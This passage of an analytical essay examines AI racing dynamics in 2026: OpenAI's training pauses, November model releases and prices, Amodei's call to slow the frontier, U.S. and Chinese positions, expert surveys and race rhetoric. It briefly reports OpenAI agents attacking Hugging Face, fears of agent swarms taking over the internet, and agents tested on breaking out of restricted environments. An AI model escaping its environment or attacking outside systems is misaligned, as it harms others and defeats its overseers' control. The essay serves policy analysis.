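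These decisions show that a developer can slow down despite competition, but not that it could do so for long. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly half the seven weeks that the typical leader on Epoch AI's index kept its place. Both followed frightening incidents in OpenAI's own systems, and carrying on could have exposed the company to lawsuits or regulation. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, once the risk is high enough, a leader slows down at least briefly, whatever its rival does. OpenAI was not clearly the leader, but its reasoning may have been similar.

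OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. For three weeks, a rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused. If that rival had slowed down because OpenAI did, it would have kept losing time without knowing it. This risk makes it harder for companies to trust each other's pauses.

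### The releases of November 2026

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If this model replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on the original October date. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists dates and prices for the many other models released around the same time. The prices are per million tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure the text their models read and write.

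| Date | Model | Company | Price for input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 / $40 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $2 / $10, doubling in December |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | $1.50 / $4.50 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 / $40 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3 / $15 |

Releases had become more frequent. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in an Indian newspaper, counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, or one every three and a half days. The same companies had released 32 earlier in the year, about one every nine days. The pauses, and the public calls for a slower pace that followed them, hadn't reduced the number of products reaching customers. The count includes small and specialized models along with flagships, so the technology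 was not necessarily advancing two and a half times as fast.

TecAdmin writes that OpenAI "answered" the other companies with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days after Fable 5.2. OpenAI could have set the price in response, since a company can change a price on the morning of a launch, but it can hardly have developed a flagship model in eight days. Fable 5.1 had cost $50 per million output tokens, and Willison's calculation implies that GPT-6 Astra did too. Anthropic cut its price to $40 on 9 November, and OpenAI charged the same for its new model on the 17th. Falling costs may instead have led both companies to the same round number.

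## What developers, governments and the public say about racing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this "would be better for the world", but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin* because the firms in their model also want to stop only if their rivals do.

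An executive with no wish to stop could have given the same answer as Hassabis, because a promise to pause if everyone else does never has to be kept as long as somebody is sure to carry on. Developers and officials make many statements like this about why they race and what would make them stop, and most of them stand to gain from what they say.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a short public statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down,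 but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This was too strong, since OpenAI paused some of its own training within weeks. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A company worried about the pace may keep racing because it thinks its rivals aren't worried. A public list of signatories makes it harder to believe that rivals are unconcerned, though it doesn't prove that anyone would stop.

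Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

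If Amodei's account of his reasons is accurate, a rival's demonstration made him want to slow down. The attack showed that OpenAI's agents were capable, but he saw it mainly as bad news about the technology. He thought that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

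His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step may break antitrust law, because it would involve competitors agreeing to slow down together. Felstead (2026) had raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic first suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

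The other companies' leaders responded within two days, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, a promise that outsiders can check. He added that companies needn't wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption to start working on safety. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

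Amodei's critics doubted his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would suit the company in the lead. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, similarly accuses Anthropic of exploiting a real threat from China to get regulations that would entrench its position.

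A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would hurt those further behind, so self-interest doesn't explain their support for one. Musk's company might still gain if only the leaders slowed down. A company that is behind therefore has a reason to praise restraint, whether or not it plans to slow down itself.

Product launches are a poor test of the companies' sincerity. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* says the first week of October "did not look like a pause", as Anthropic released a cheap new model and OpenAI a new version of the ChatGPT interface. But Amodei wanted companies to improve their most capable systems more slowly, which they can do while selling more of what they already have.

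### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He also called fear of AI a "hoax", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*).

Trump believed his country was winning and used its lead as the reason to keep going, rather than reacting to a feat that had left it behind. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that this winner-takes-all view has taken hold of Washington, including most of its think tanks. Both parties express it, and Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind "everywhere".

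American policy did not always match this view. The government allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this as a sign that the government wasn't consistently racing. If second place were worth nothing, selling the other side the means to catch up would be strange. Officials may have thought the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that reasoning concerns trade and influence, and it assumes the contest will last for years.

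The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, presented Amodei's proposal as a move in the race, calling it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This wasn't a formal government statement, but the suspicion had some basis, because Amodei wanted both to slow down and to widen the American lead through export controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation. Anthropic had written separately that democracies "must lead" and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In Jervis's spiral model, each side overlooks how threatening its own precautions look to the other.

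China's aims are harder to determine. Its government has openly sought leadership in AI since its 2017 plan, but that is different from rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Superintelligence might give one country lasting control over the others. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is attempting such a rush, and they see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. The absence of public signs proves little by itself, since the United States and the Soviet Union said nothing about their bomb projects. The relative lack of secrecy is somewhat better evidence that China is not rushing, although a country that is behind has less to hide.

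The New Indian Express applies a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to this disagreement. The model has two players and four possible outcomes. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and whether superintelligence is possible.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both players pause |
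| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both players race |

The newspaper argues that Amodei's essay assumes Subversion, with China as the follower that won't stop. In the model, the follower gives up its sprint when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore do more to bring about a pause than export controls, but the essay has much more about chips. Remarks like Trump's and Bessent's work against a pause, because in the model an agreement is harder to reach the more each side believes the winner will gain.

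### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the survey defined as developers or states racing for advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems.

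The experts rated the severity of competition at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). With practical and affordable precautions, their estimate fell to 7 percent. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about as much, but only to 12 percent. The experts may have thought that the dangers of racing were easier to reduce, though Saeri and colleagues say their study can't establish this.

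The survey counted either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the 16.6 percent covers disasters of very different severity. Only experts on a given risk rated its severity. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five chosen most often. Specialists may overestimate the danger they study, or other experts may not have thought much about it.

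The survey can't show that rivals make developers rush, because its definition already linked racing to unsafe releases. The experts estimated how much harm such racing would do. Their answers suggest that many specialists take the problem seriously, but don't show how a developer responds when a competitor releases a better model.

The experts also thought that users and the general public were the most exposed to AI's risks and had little responsibility for reducing them. Whether the public wants to race is a separate question, and polls on it need careful wording, because a person can sensibly want the United States to stay ahead of China and also want companies to test their models thoroughly. A politician could cite the first answer to argue for racing and the second to argue for slowing down. A more informative poll would make people choose, for instance between a six-month lead with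 little testing and no lead with thorough testing. Politicians can also misjudge the public mood, as many seem to have done after Sputnik.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in June 2024. Rendall and colleagues summarize his argument, which they dispute. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, and he thought that if China wouldn't stop, American restraint would only help China build it first. He also argued that a lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use part of it to spend extra time on safety at the most dangerous stage. The lead would put the United States in a strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

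Racing may not lengthen a lead by much if the follower learns from the leader. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in 36 months and China in 42. An American sprint cuts the 36 months to 24, but Chinese developers learn from American releases, which cuts their 42 months to 33. The American lead grows from six months to nine. The United States gains three months to spend on safety at the end, but the world has 12 fewer months to prepare.

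That could still be worthwhile if safety research is most useful near the end of development. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that three months of work on an almost finished system might teach researchers more than a year of work on weaker ones. The argument then depends on whether the leader would stop for those three months with a rival close behind. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern for keeping superintelligence under control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend.

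Critics also object that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. Some analysts argue that spies would soon erase any lead. These objections show that reaching superintelligence first wouldn't remove the danger that Aschenbrenner feared, though a Chinese lead could still be harmful.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that there is no race, because AI has no finish line and knowledge about it leaks too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models and trained their own models on them.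 Arbel and Tokson's main example is OpenAI's o1, which they think showed competitors that reasoning models would work and led DeepSeek to produce R1 four months later. The link is less clear than they suggest, because DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories, capital and practical know-how. AI may come to resemble these technologies. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models, and democracies have far more of it than China. The durability of a lead in AI therefore depends partly on whether ideas or chips are the main constraint, which can change. Arbel and Tokson think o1 made ideas more important and so gave Chinese developers an opening.

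Even a brief lead would matter if the leader could use it to disable its rivals. Arbel and Tokson respond that a lasting military victory would require conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation, and that attacking a peaceful competitor would be an abomination. That moral objection won't reassure anyone who fears that China would attack. They argue more convincingly that even very advanced AI might not be able to disarm a nuclear power, because many nuclear weapons systems aren't connected to networks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

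Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is the best reason to think that a small lead could become a large one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. They wrote in May, four months before Amodei reported that self-improvement had begun to make AI advance drastically faster. If he is right, their conclusion is less secure, though speeding up every company at once wouldn't make any one company's lead permanent.

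### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way. Arbel and Tokson develop this concern, arguing that such talk can itself set off a security dilemma because China's response then seems to prove that the race was real.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since reached a stronger conclusion, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

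People who warn of a race usually want something. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025. It told the president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, said chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The table adds examples from Arbel and Tokson and from Rendall and colleagues.

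| Who | What they said about the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | The United States should race to build AGI | A government program like the Manhattan Project |
| White House, July 2025 | America must win, as it won the space race | Fewer rules for AI companies |
| A technology lobbyist | State-by-state rules would slow America down against China | A ban on state regulation of AI |
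| Chhabra for Anthropic, December 2025 | Chips could let China catch up | Limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking tools |

Each request would benefit the people who made it. Lighter rules would save technology companies money, and chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that companies and their allies have used the arms-race argument since the mid-2010s, including against a federal privacy law and antitrust reforms. The argument is probably popular partly because it is useful against such different laws.

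Still, a claim can be true even if someone profits from it. The arms maker H. H. Mulliner wanted naval orders in 1909, but Germany was building dreadnoughts, though fewer than the British feared.

China is also an active competitor, not just a subject of American talk. Its 2017 plan appeared well before most of the American statements above, and its companies compete hard. Race talk may have intensified this competition and made it more military without creating it. To show how much race talk contributed, researchers would have to find Chinese decisions that changed because of what Americans said, as the Soviet satellite decision did in 1955.

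### "Sputnik moment"

People often call an unwelcome foreign success a "Sputnik moment", and they use the phrase for different purposes. President Obama applied it to his own generation in 2011 when seeking money for research, especially on clean energy. Kai-Fu Lee used it to explain Chinese enthusiasm for AI after AlphaGo's victory. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. In an earlier essay against safety regulation, he had named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI.

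The comparison between Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1 is inexact, because Sputnik put the Soviet Union ahead in space, whereas R1 matched a kind of model that OpenAI had shown four months before. Americans also used Sputnik to argue for everything from scholarships to missiles, so the comparison doesn't point to a single remedy. Someone who calls an event a "Sputnik moment" today is mainly claiming that it is urgent enough to override the usual objections about cost or safety, and they need to defend that claim separately.

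### How much stated fear can show

A statement is evidence of fear only if someone without the fear would have been less likely to make it. Suppose a company opposes a new law, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the company fears China or just dislikes regulation. Suppose also that a company that fears China would mention it 95 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would mention it 90 percent of the time. If the company mentions China, the probability that it fears China rises from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

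If the company now turns away profitable Chinese customers, which a frightened company would do 30 percent of the time and an unfrightened one 5 percent, the chance that it is frightened rises to 86 percent. Anthropic did something similar in September 2025, when it barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, from using its models. This probably cost it some revenue, so it is better evidence of concern than the company's speeches. But the ban also made Claude harder for competitors to copy, so the decision may have been partly commercial.

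A sincere fear may not be the cause of what a company does. A laboratory's leaders can worry about China and also want money, fame or the satisfaction of building something new. If those other motives were enough on their own, the laboratory would work just as fast without competition from China. Leaders may not know whether this is true of them, particularly if they have given the same reasons for their work for years.

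Private documents are usually more reliable than public statements because their writers aren't trying to impress voters, investors or regulators. OpenAI's founders discussed their fear of Google in emails long before they were trying to win a lawsuit. But people can also have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses, as Korolev had when he wanted a satellite. His letter is convincing evidence mainly because the Soviet leaders changed their minds after he sent it.

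The best evidence that an AI company responded to a rival's launch would be its spending plan from shortly before the launch, the revised plan from shortly after, and a record of the discussion in between. A spending increase that the board had already scheduled wouldn't count as a response, even if the company publicly blamed its rival. Unannounced decisions, such as moving engineers to a new model or cutting short a safety test, would be especially useful because the company couldn't have made them for show.

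The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in might see some of these records. Amodei wants them to check safety practices and report incidents, not to study motives. But if they could also publish the dates when companies approved and began their largest training runs, outsiders could at least rule out rival launches that came too late to have caused those runs.
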